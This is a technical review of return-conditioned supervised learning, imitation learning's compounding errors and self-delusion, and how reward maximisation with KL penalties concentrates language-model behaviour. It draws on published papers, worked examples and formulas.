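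This is the best support for Jang's suggestion that a model can learn the process of improvement by supervised learning. But the episodes were short, at most 50 steps in the navigation tasks, and Laskin and colleagues name longer episodes as the main obstacle. The learning histories, like Gato's demonstrations, came from RL.

### When a high score was luck

Return-conditioning has a basic flaw in games of chance. Suppose action A gives a return of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while action B always gives 5. The recorded players chose each action half the time. A model trained on unlimited recordings responds to requests for different returns as follows.

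| Requested return | Action chosen | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | 5 |
| 0 | A | 1 |

The model's prediction is correct, because every recorded player who earned 10 had chosen A. But the user wanted to know which action earns the most on average. Imitating the top 5% of trajectories also fails, because they are exactly the lucky plays of A. Requesting 5 solves the problem here, but the user has to know that 5 is the best return anyone can reliably get.

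Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for what the ideal model does:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents chose action a in situation s, and P(g | s, a) is how often they then obtained the return g. This is Bayes' rule with β as the prior.

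Those habits can keep the model from playing optimally no matter what outcome is requested. Suppose one action wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, but the recorded players chose the better action only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model conditioned on winning picks the better action half the time and wins 50% of its games. The players won only 18%, but always choosing the better action would win 90%.

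Action A returns 10 every time in the recordings selected for that return, but only a tenth of the time in the real game. Selecting by outcome has changed the game's apparent odds. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that, with enough data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if selecting by that outcome leaves the environment's odds unchanged.

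Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help predict what happens next in the environment. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the gamble above, every play of A would get the label 1 and every play of B the label 5, so the highest return available to request would be 5, and requesting it would select B.

Paster and colleagues tested this on three games that involve chance. On a gambling task where the best possible average score is 1, ESPER and CQL both scored 1.0 and Decision Transformer scored −0.02. On a version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER reached the target tile in 81% of games, CQL in 70% and Decision Transformer in 57%. Training on all 5 million frames of the 2048 data instead of 5% of them didn't improve the return-conditioned model.

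In the third game, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER averaged 0.99 and CQL 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. Decision Transformer's score is 0.8 in the paper's results table but at most 0.2 in its text. ESPER needs an accurate model of how the environment responds, and its training can be unstable. Like value estimates in RL, ESPER averages over luck, so it brings back part of what return-conditioning had left out.

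### Joining trajectories and asking for more than the data holds

Return conditioning can also fail when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose some hikers start at a car park, walk to a bridge and turn back. Others start in a village, cross the same bridge and reach the summit, which is worth a reward of 1. Nobody in the records went from the car park to the summit, but the records contain every step of the way. Dynamic programming works backwards from the summit. The bridge is worth 1 because the summit follows it, so the path from the car park to the bridge is worth 1 too. A return-conditioned model has no example of anyone who started at the car park and earned 1. If its input also includes the history, then at the bridge it predicts that a hiker from the car park will turn back, as all such hikers in the records did.

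RL researchers call this joining of partial trajectories stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it with a simulated point that had to move around a wall. In an easy version, the trajectories from the starting area led toward places from which other trajectories reached the goal. A simple network without memory did almost as well as dynamic programming, while Decision Transformer, which takes the history as input, failed completely. When they added trajectories that led from the start in a different direction, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded in the easy version only because the most common behaviour happened to lead the right way.

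Conditioning on a goal location instead of a reward can help with stitching. Emmons and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks to predict actions from either a desired reward or a desired location. In one group of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through mazes, which required recombining parts of the recordings used for training. The networks averaged 25.6 points out of 100 when conditioned on the reward and 53.5 when conditioned on the goal location. The higher score beat Decision Transformer's 19.8 and was about level with the published 50.6 for CQL.

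Emmons and colleagues speculate that coordinates help a network generalise because they carry information about space. This supports Jang's advice to choose the description carefully, but coordinates also give the model extra help, since someone has to know where the reward is. Results were weaker with recordings of random behaviour. On simulated walking and hopping tasks, the reward-conditioned networks averaged 3.8 on such data, against 10.1 for CQL.

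The same paper shows that requests for unusual returns can be unreliable. One dataset mixed recordings of a mediocre walking robot with those of an expert. The network could imitate either robot but no level of performance in between. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced 105.

When a request exceeds every return in the data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero, and the result depends on how the network extrapolates. Extrapolation sometimes works, as on the Atari game Seaquest, where Decision Transformer exceeded the highest recorded return when asked to. Srivastava and colleagues also request more than their agent usually earns, but the agent then plays the game and adds the actual result to its data. A model trained once on fixed recordings cannot find out this way that a request was unrealistic.

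### The conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning works under three conditions. Enough recorded trajectories must have earned the requested return, the environment must be almost free of chance, and the user must subtract rewards as they arrive. With unlimited data, the shortfall between the requested and average return is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

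where H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1, α is the minimum share of recorded trajectories from any starting state that earned the requested return, and ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected result. For a ten-step task with ε at one in a thousand and α at 5%, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. Without any chance it is zero, and a request for the best possible return gets it.

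The first condition is often the hardest to meet, because a high return can require many good choices in a row. If the recorded agents make each of ten necessary choices only a tenth of the time, about one trajectory in ten billion contains all ten. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially, on the order of 10^(H/2). Dynamic programming needs only examples of the individual steps, because it can combine steps from different trajectories.

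The problem also appeared in one experiment where a point moved at random around a small goal area surrounded by a ring that gave negative rewards. Almost every path that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, the models did well, though not as well as the best offline RL method.

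Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, beat the dynamic programming methods on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert trajectories, dynamic programming caught up. Return-conditioning is therefore a good choice for small sets of skilled but imperfect demonstrations in predictable settings, and it is simpler and more stable to train. But it is not a general replacement for RL, because it fails on tasks that dynamic programming can solve from the same data.

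### Return-conditioning in 2025 and 2026

The experiments above used small networks on games and simulated robots, and larger models might extrapolate better. A larger model would not fix the error in the gamble, however, because the wrong answer there is the correct prediction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Decision Transformer as a way to do offline RL, but it lists stitching as "the central limitation" and covers several variants meant to overcome it. One of them, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, relabels trajectories with values estimated by dynamic programming.

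*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) seeks improvements with theoretical guarantees. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a request can specify several returns at once, which is useful when an agent must earn reward while respecting a safety limit.

Conditioning on language, which Jang preferred, has become far more common than conditioning on a target return. People direct chatbots and software agents by describing what they want. But recent generalist agents are still trained with RL as well. *OmniActor* (2025) describes GEA, an agent for robots, games and computer interfaces, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning and then RL on new attempts.

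*SEAgent* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. Its developers first trained one agent by RL across several computer programs, but it did worse than agents that each specialised in one program. They then trained the specialists by RL, taught a single model to predict the specialists' successful trajectories, and gave that model further RL across all the programs. The resulting agent beat both the first agent and the combined performance of the specialists. Supervised prediction merged the skills, much as in Gato, but RL produced them and later improved the merged agent.

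## What learning from recorded behaviour leaves out

A model's predictions don't affect what comes next in a recording, but once the model acts, its choices determine what it sees, and it can reach situations that the recordings don't contain. It may also treat its own earlier choices as evidence of something that only the recorded people knew. These problems are separate from the failures of return-conditioning and also affect plain imitation of an expert.

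### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a model learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no images from the edge of the road or examples of steering back from it. If the model steers slightly wrong and drifts to the edge, it has to act where it has the least data. This makes a second mistake more likely, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

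Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the model's error rate in the situations the expert visits. Then

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

One factor of T arises because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because that mistake can cause errors at every later step.

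For example, let ε be one in a thousand, and suppose the car never gets back on the road after its first mistake, so every later step is a mistake too. Over 100 steps, the model then makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect. Over 1,000 steps it makes 368, compared with 1, so a drive ten times longer has about 75 times as many mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current model drives, an expert labels each situation the model reaches with the right action, and the next model trains on all the data collected so far. If a model has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost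 if the expert takes over afterwards. With u at 2 and ε at 0.001, the total cost of the 1,000-step drive is at most 2 higher than the expert's. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

DAgger uses no rewards, and the model still learns by predicting the expert's actions. Compounding error is therefore a reason to let a model act during training, as RL does, but not specifically to train it on rewards. However, DAgger needs an expert available during training. According to Vedder, robotics laboratories now base their fine-tuning on DAgger, but having people correct a robot on every new task isn't sustainable.

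### When longer tasks do no extra harm

The square in Ross and Bagnell's bound is a worst case, and language models write thousands of tokens without accumulating as much error as it allows. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains how this is possible. It analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, and measures the share of whole trajectories in which the model departs from the expert at any point, rather than the number of wrong actions. The model can lose at most the entire reward R by departing, however early it does so, so the expected shortfall is at most R times that share. Minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole trajectories, so the share falls as recordings accumulate, regardless of their length.

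For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8 × R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. With a million possible policies, 10,000 recordings and δ at 1%, the imitator loses at most 1.5% of the maximum reward. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula.

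The result requires the expert's policy to be among those the model can represent. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise |Π| grows with the task's length. Finally, the total reward must have a fixed limit. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, although not to its square.

If the expert's actions vary at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. This case is often more realistic, because people seldom act identically each time. When every step also earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

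In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. They also prove that, under their conditions, consulting an expert during training has no general advantage over learning from recordings, though they expect it to help in practice for reasons their theory doesn't cover.

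One such reason is that a real model may be unable to represent its source exactly. No finite network captures the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with sequence length. Suppose the best available model differs from the source by 0.0001, on a measure of distance between distributions over whole sequences. Next-token prediction over 1,000 tokens may produce a model that differs by on the order of 0.1. No training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in general. Another estimation method can, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

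Robots face a harder version of the problem, because a steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range and a model never matches the expert's value exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two possible worlds that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Any policy that imitates the expert closely enough to match the data makes one of the two unstable. In a simulation built on this idea, applying no control eventually worked better than every policy learned from the demonstrations.

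That result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time and add at most a fixed amount of noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at once (action chunking) reduced the errors, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover enough different situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately collecting more varied data. In an unstable system, however, no method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. This includes offline RL, so the limitation comes from the recordings rather than from training on prediction instead of reward.

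### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A second problem remains even if a model predicts its data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

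When an expert who knows where the prize is opens box 1, that is good evidence that the prize is there. A model trained only on such cases can make the same inference from its own choice of box 1, even though that choice is no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The error can also prevent a model from learning from failure. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 1 is the best as if machine 3 is, so the odds that the best machine is 3 rather than 1 should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert would choose machine 3 six times as often if it were the best than if machine 1 were. A model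 that treats its own choice as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3, which doubles them after a loss.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for such a model. In two of them it settled mainly on a wrong machine, and in one of those it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five. They also ran a version that learned from the payouts but did not treat its own choices as evidence. In all three of its runs, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

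Calculating that correction requires knowing what the expert knew and how it affected their choices. Recordings generally don't reveal this, even if they include every possible sequence of events, so more recordings don't help. An expert who is present can correct the model directly. The model chooses a machine, the expert says which one they would have played, and the model trains to predict that answer. Over many games, it learns to infer which machine is best from the payouts and not from its own guesses. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it addresses an error that would remain even if the model fitted the expert's recorded behaviour perfectly.

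Practice can also remove the delusion without an expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned to expect success after moving the last switches. The researchers then had it play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on the results. The KL divergence between its predictions of success and the actual outcomes fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so practice had mainly corrected its predictions about its own play. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%, which shows how much the recordings had contributed.

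A related error concerns the model's own future actions. In a game from the same paper, the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and everything else loses. Random players win more often after starting with a heart, because few of those who start with a diamond go on to choose two more. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because its first choice reflects how random players would finish the game. If it did start with a diamond, it would always choose two more and win.

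Retraining this model on its own winning games raises the share of diamond openings to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent. This remedy is already a simple form of RL, because keeping the successes and refitting to them is the same procedure that concentrated the walkers on the left-hand path.

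Language models are prone to self-delusion because people write from knowledge that isn't in the text. A model that guesses who wrote a research paper may then treat its guess as established, since a person who names an author usually has a reason to. Vedder writes that early chat models treated their own wrong answers as evidence, and credits RL with removing most of this behaviour. Under RL, a model that can't withdraw a false statement scores badly on problems with many steps. Self-delusion is also weaker when the context contains most of what the writer knew, so Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible in many practical settings.

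### Whether imitators can outperform their demonstrators

A model trained only to match the people in its data can sometimes do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to a chosen limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

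They did this only at a low sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move more often. Suppose the players in the data find the best move in a position 40% of the time and make each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A model that samples from its predictions also finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays its most probable move finds it every time. In effect, the second model takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their errors are split among six blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that without such a change in sampling, a perfect predictor of equally represented experts can't outperform the best of them on average.

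Voting doesn't help with mistakes that most players share. If 60% of players make the same losing move in a position, the low-temperature model always makes it too. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The moves played from the same position varied less in its training games, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players' errors therefore did not cancel out. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the rate of best moves from 22.6% to 29.6%, and most of the benefit came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as removing errors and say it provides no evidence that the model finds solutions beyond those of human experts.

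*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. If people mostly write about what they know, a model can learn chemistry from chemists and cooking from cooks, and so know more overall than any of them. It can also combine knowledge from different experts to answer questions that none could answer alone, if the data contains enough varied examples of such combinations. The paper doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. AI systems have since found proofs for open mathematical problems, but the leading models train on rewards as well as text, so those proofs don't show what a model can discover through prediction alone.

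An imitator can, however, learn a method of discovery and use it to find out something new. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in small worlds of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximise a chosen variable. A model learned to imitate the program from recordings in which D never influenced E. In the test worlds, D was the main influence on E. The model ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more often than they matched simpler rules based on correlations.

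In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, the model also learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations absent from its training data. Chinchilla, trained only on text, could apply similar strategies when its prompt included a few examples with explanations. The models had to be able to intervene during the test, because observation alone wasn't enough.

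These models avoided self-delusion because the expert began each episode knowing no more than they did, and everything the expert later acted on came from experiments in the recordings. Imitation is therefore more reliable when the data shows people finding things out than when it shows only what they did once they knew. The models in this study still learned a strategy for experimenting that someone had already designed, and their training would not have rewarded them for finding a better one.

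### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument that agents need to go beyond human data is the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, and that in fields such as mathematics and programming it is close to exhausted as a source of progress. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods. Where possible, rewards should be based on measured results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant. They prefer this to having people rate actions before seeing the results, because an agent trained on such ratings has trouble learning ideas whose value its raters can't recognise.

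Sutton also argued, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change the world. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he appears with his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed, Sutton calls having a goal a central part of intelligence and says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also says all learning should be continual, with no separate training phase. He and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent must keep updating its approximations as it meets new parts of the world.

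A predictor can act as if it had a goal even though its training objective contains none, because a prompt can give it one to imitate, as *Simulators* describes. The stronger form of Sutton's point is that a predictor imitating someone who pursues a goal was never corrected during training based on whether its own attempts succeeded. This objection counts against agents trained on prediction alone, but much less against the language models of 2026, which are also trained with RL.

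Continual learning is a separate requirement, and RL doesn't automatically meet it. AlphaZero's weights also stopped changing when its training ended. Learning from experience doesn't require reward either, since an agent could act, observe the results and train to predict them. Someone could therefore accept most of what Sutton says about experience and still favour a predictive objective, as long as the predictions cover the agent's own actions.

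### Training on reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, arguing that developers should replace prediction as the first stage of training because prediction leaves a model with habits that later RL can't undo. Their main precedent is Go, where AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games.

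AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo in its network and other details, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 9 × 9 board. One program learned by RL from scratch. Others first learned to predict the moves of the top 100 human players, then trained by RL with a penalty on KL divergence from the imitation policy, as is common in RLHF.

| Opponent of the program trained only by RL | Share of games won by that program |
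|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a strong penalty (0.5) | 92% |
| Imitation, then RL with a weaker penalty (0.1) | 66% |

The human-trained programs did better when the penalty for departing from human play was weaker. Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches can arrive at the same policy. The results therefore show that holding a program close to human play makes it perform worse, but they give little evidence about whether starting from human play does lasting harm. Han and colleagues reply that language models need the penalty because without it they tend to drift into gibberish that still earns reward.

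Their experiment with a language model has a similar limitation. They trained Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained model, to identify which of four vectors is perpendicular to a given one. RL alone raised its score on new problems from 89% to 93%. Supervised fine-tuning on questions with bare answers, followed by RL, lowered it to 80%, even though the score on the training problems reached 100%. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately, so it never produced the intermediate steps that RL might have reinforced. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on answers that omit the intermediate steps. But both versions, including the better one, started from a model pretrained on text.

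They also gave 2024 language models simple tasks in two deliberately obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. They take this as a sign that the models' reasoning was tied to familiar syntax. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL training, did best in the first language. In the second, Befunge, it was no better than GPT-4o at printing two-letter words, and both models failed every problem on factorials and Fibonacci numbers.

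Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. A player on the small 9×9 board has at most 82 choices per turn, including passing, and a game between two random players still has a winner, so even the first game provides a useful reward. A randomly initialised language model has no such opponent and must choose from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so it would almost never earn a reward.

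Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch on natural language is infeasible for this reason. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, gradually increasing the difficulty, and later transferring the reasoning skills to language. With ten symbols, a random five-symbol answer is right once in 100,000 attempts, which a computer can manage. Whether the skills would transfer is untested. Their evidence is indirect, such as the common practice of pretraining on code before natural language, and that pretraining is itself a form of prediction. They also acknowledge that poorly chosen artificial tasks could limit a model as much as human text does. Sutton and Javed would probably object more strongly, since they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and doubt that any simulator can match the complexity of the world.

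## How reward maximisation concentrates behaviour

Training on reward, whether from the start or after pretraining, does not require a model to keep more than one good way of doing something. At the fork, the policy with the highest expected reward always went left. In longer tasks too, if the agent can observe everything that matters, each situation has at least one action that leads to the highest expected total reward, and a policy that always chooses such an action does as well as possible. If a walk has ten forks and both paths are equally good at each one, there are 1,024 best routes, and a walker who knows only one of them still gets the maximum reward.

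Choosing randomly between actions can be worthwhile when some information is hidden. Suppose two forks look identical, but the goal lies to the left of one and to the right of the other, and a walker without memory returns to the fork after every wrong turn. A walker who always goes left will never reach the goal from the second fork, but one who chooses at random will eventually reach it from either. A language model sees the whole text so far, so this exception rarely matters when it answers a single question.

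Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result for language models distribution collapse. The optimum puts all probability on the texts with the highest reward, so a model rewarded for good poems would answer every request with the same poem. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible text. Korbak and colleagues accept, however, that in some tasks, such as translation, people may want only the best answer.

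RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward. A policy that always repeats one correct solution then scores the same as one that uses a hundred, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The objective favours neither policy, but training still tends to produce the narrow one because of how the individual updates work.

### Why the leading answer gains most

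A neural network gives each action a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, the logit of action a changes in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

Suppose that going left and going right both earn 1 and staying earns 0. Under the 50/30/20 policy, the average reward is 0.8.

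| Action | Probability | Reward minus average | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| Right | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| Stay | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

Left gains more than right for the same reward because the model goes left more often and so reinforces that choice more often. The update widens left's lead, which increases its advantage in the next update. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general rule that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their gradients, which is 0.04 here.

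If the walkers' policy follows this gradient exactly, it is about 78/21/1 when the probability of staying has fallen to 1%, and about 90/10/0.1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly eight times as long as getting to 1%, because the gradients shrink as mistakes become rare. In the limit, the probability of going right falls to zero. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common RLVR methods follow the same average path at different speeds. The theory therefore predicts a steady drift towards one answer, which may be far from complete when training stops.

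A higher starting probability can even outweigh a better reward for a while. Suppose left earns 1 and has a probability of 20%, while right earns 0.9 and has a probability of 60%. Right's gradient is then 0.096 and left's is 0.052, so the second-best action pulls further ahead. With exact gradients, left would catch up once staying became rare. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and the model may have almost stopped trying left by that point.

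In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With 16 attempts per group, an answer with a 1% probability appears in only 15% of groups, and one with a 0.1% probability in 1.6%. An answer that doesn't appear isn't reinforced, and it loses probability to answers that are. Lochab and colleagues found that even when a small softmax policy began with equal probabilities, one correct answer came to dominate, and which one it was depended on chance.

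Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, disagree about the steady part of this process. In their analysis, GRPO on average preserves the ratios between correct answers, and variety is lost only through chance. Their result differs because their equations match the natural gradient, which removes the factor π(a) from the update, so the three logits change by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.8. Left and right then keep their 5:3 ratio, and the policy ends at 62.5/37.5/0. They also find that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes preferred answers towards equal probabilities. Concentration therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the use of feedback.

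Even when the average update treats all correct answers alike, chance can eliminate one of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit gene variants can die out at random. It finds that the random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of attempts in a group, so halving them takes four times as many attempts.

If chance were the main cause, larger groups should preserve more variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the group size from 16 to 24, the probability that two correct answers differed rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, so there was almost no variety in either case. But that increase should reduce the fluctuations by only about 18%, so the test is weak. Neither theory fully describes a real network, because both assume that each answer has its own adjustable logit. In a network, answers share parameters, so reinforcing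 one can also raise the probability of another that the model never tried.

### The optimum with a penalty for moving away

RLHF and some RLVR methods subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, π₀. The objective becomes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer drawn from π and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a new policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

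where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. For the walkers, rewards of 1 for left, 0.9 for right and 0 for staying give the following result.

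| β | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 0.0015% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

If left and right earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5:3 for every value of β. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches 62.5/37.5/0, which is the starting model with the wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for any pass-or-fail reward. In this limit, the total KL divergence from the starting model is −log₂ of the starting model's success rate, so making a model that is right once in a thousand attempts always right takes about 10 bits per problem.

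The same β can also have very different effects on different models. According to Dymetman, for the optimum to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

The formula multiplies the starting probability, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax never produces an exact zero, so a language model can in principle write any text. In practice, the model must produce the text often enough for training to find it.

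Suppose the jump over the fence, worth 5, starts with a probability of one in a million. At β = 1, the optimal policy jumps only about 0.006% of the time. At β = 0.1, it jumps practically every time. But the model has to try the jump before training can reinforce it, and in 1,000 groups of 16 attempts it most likely never would. The policy would settle on left or right, far from the optimum. It might still learn to jump indirectly, for example if it also trained on lower fences that it sometimes jumped by chance.

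With pass-or-fail rewards, the model's existing success rate also limits how much more likely the optimum can make a correct method. If the model already solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, conditioning on success can make each correct method at most ten times as likely, so a method used once in a million attempts rises to at most one in 100,000. But on a problem where only that method works, the optimum makes it almost certain as β approaches zero. So in theory, this kind of RL can strongly promote a rare solution to a problem the model almost never solves, but not a rare alternative to a solution it already uses often.

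### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. Training searches for the policy closest to this posterior, which is a standard way to approximate Bayesian inference. On this reading, RL conditions the model much as a prompt does for a single conversation, but it changes the weights, so the model behaves by default as if it had already received the condition.

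This version of conditioning also avoids return-conditioning's problem with luck. In the earlier gamble, a model conditioned on earning 10 chose the risky action A. RL compares the average payments, 1 for A and 5 for B, so if the two actions are equally likely at first, the optimum at β = 1 chooses B 98% of the time. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the Bayesian equivalence for whole trajectories and uses it to simulate RL for agents whose weights can't be accessed. In a game of chance, however, reweighting whole trajectories by their rewards would favour lucky ones again, because the agent controls only its own actions and not the dice.

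Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL penalty. Reward maximisation without it leads to collapse, they say, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without RL. Later results weaken the claim about collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set the penalty to zero by default in their RLVR experiments, and the models still improved substantially at mathematics and programming, even as they became much more certain.

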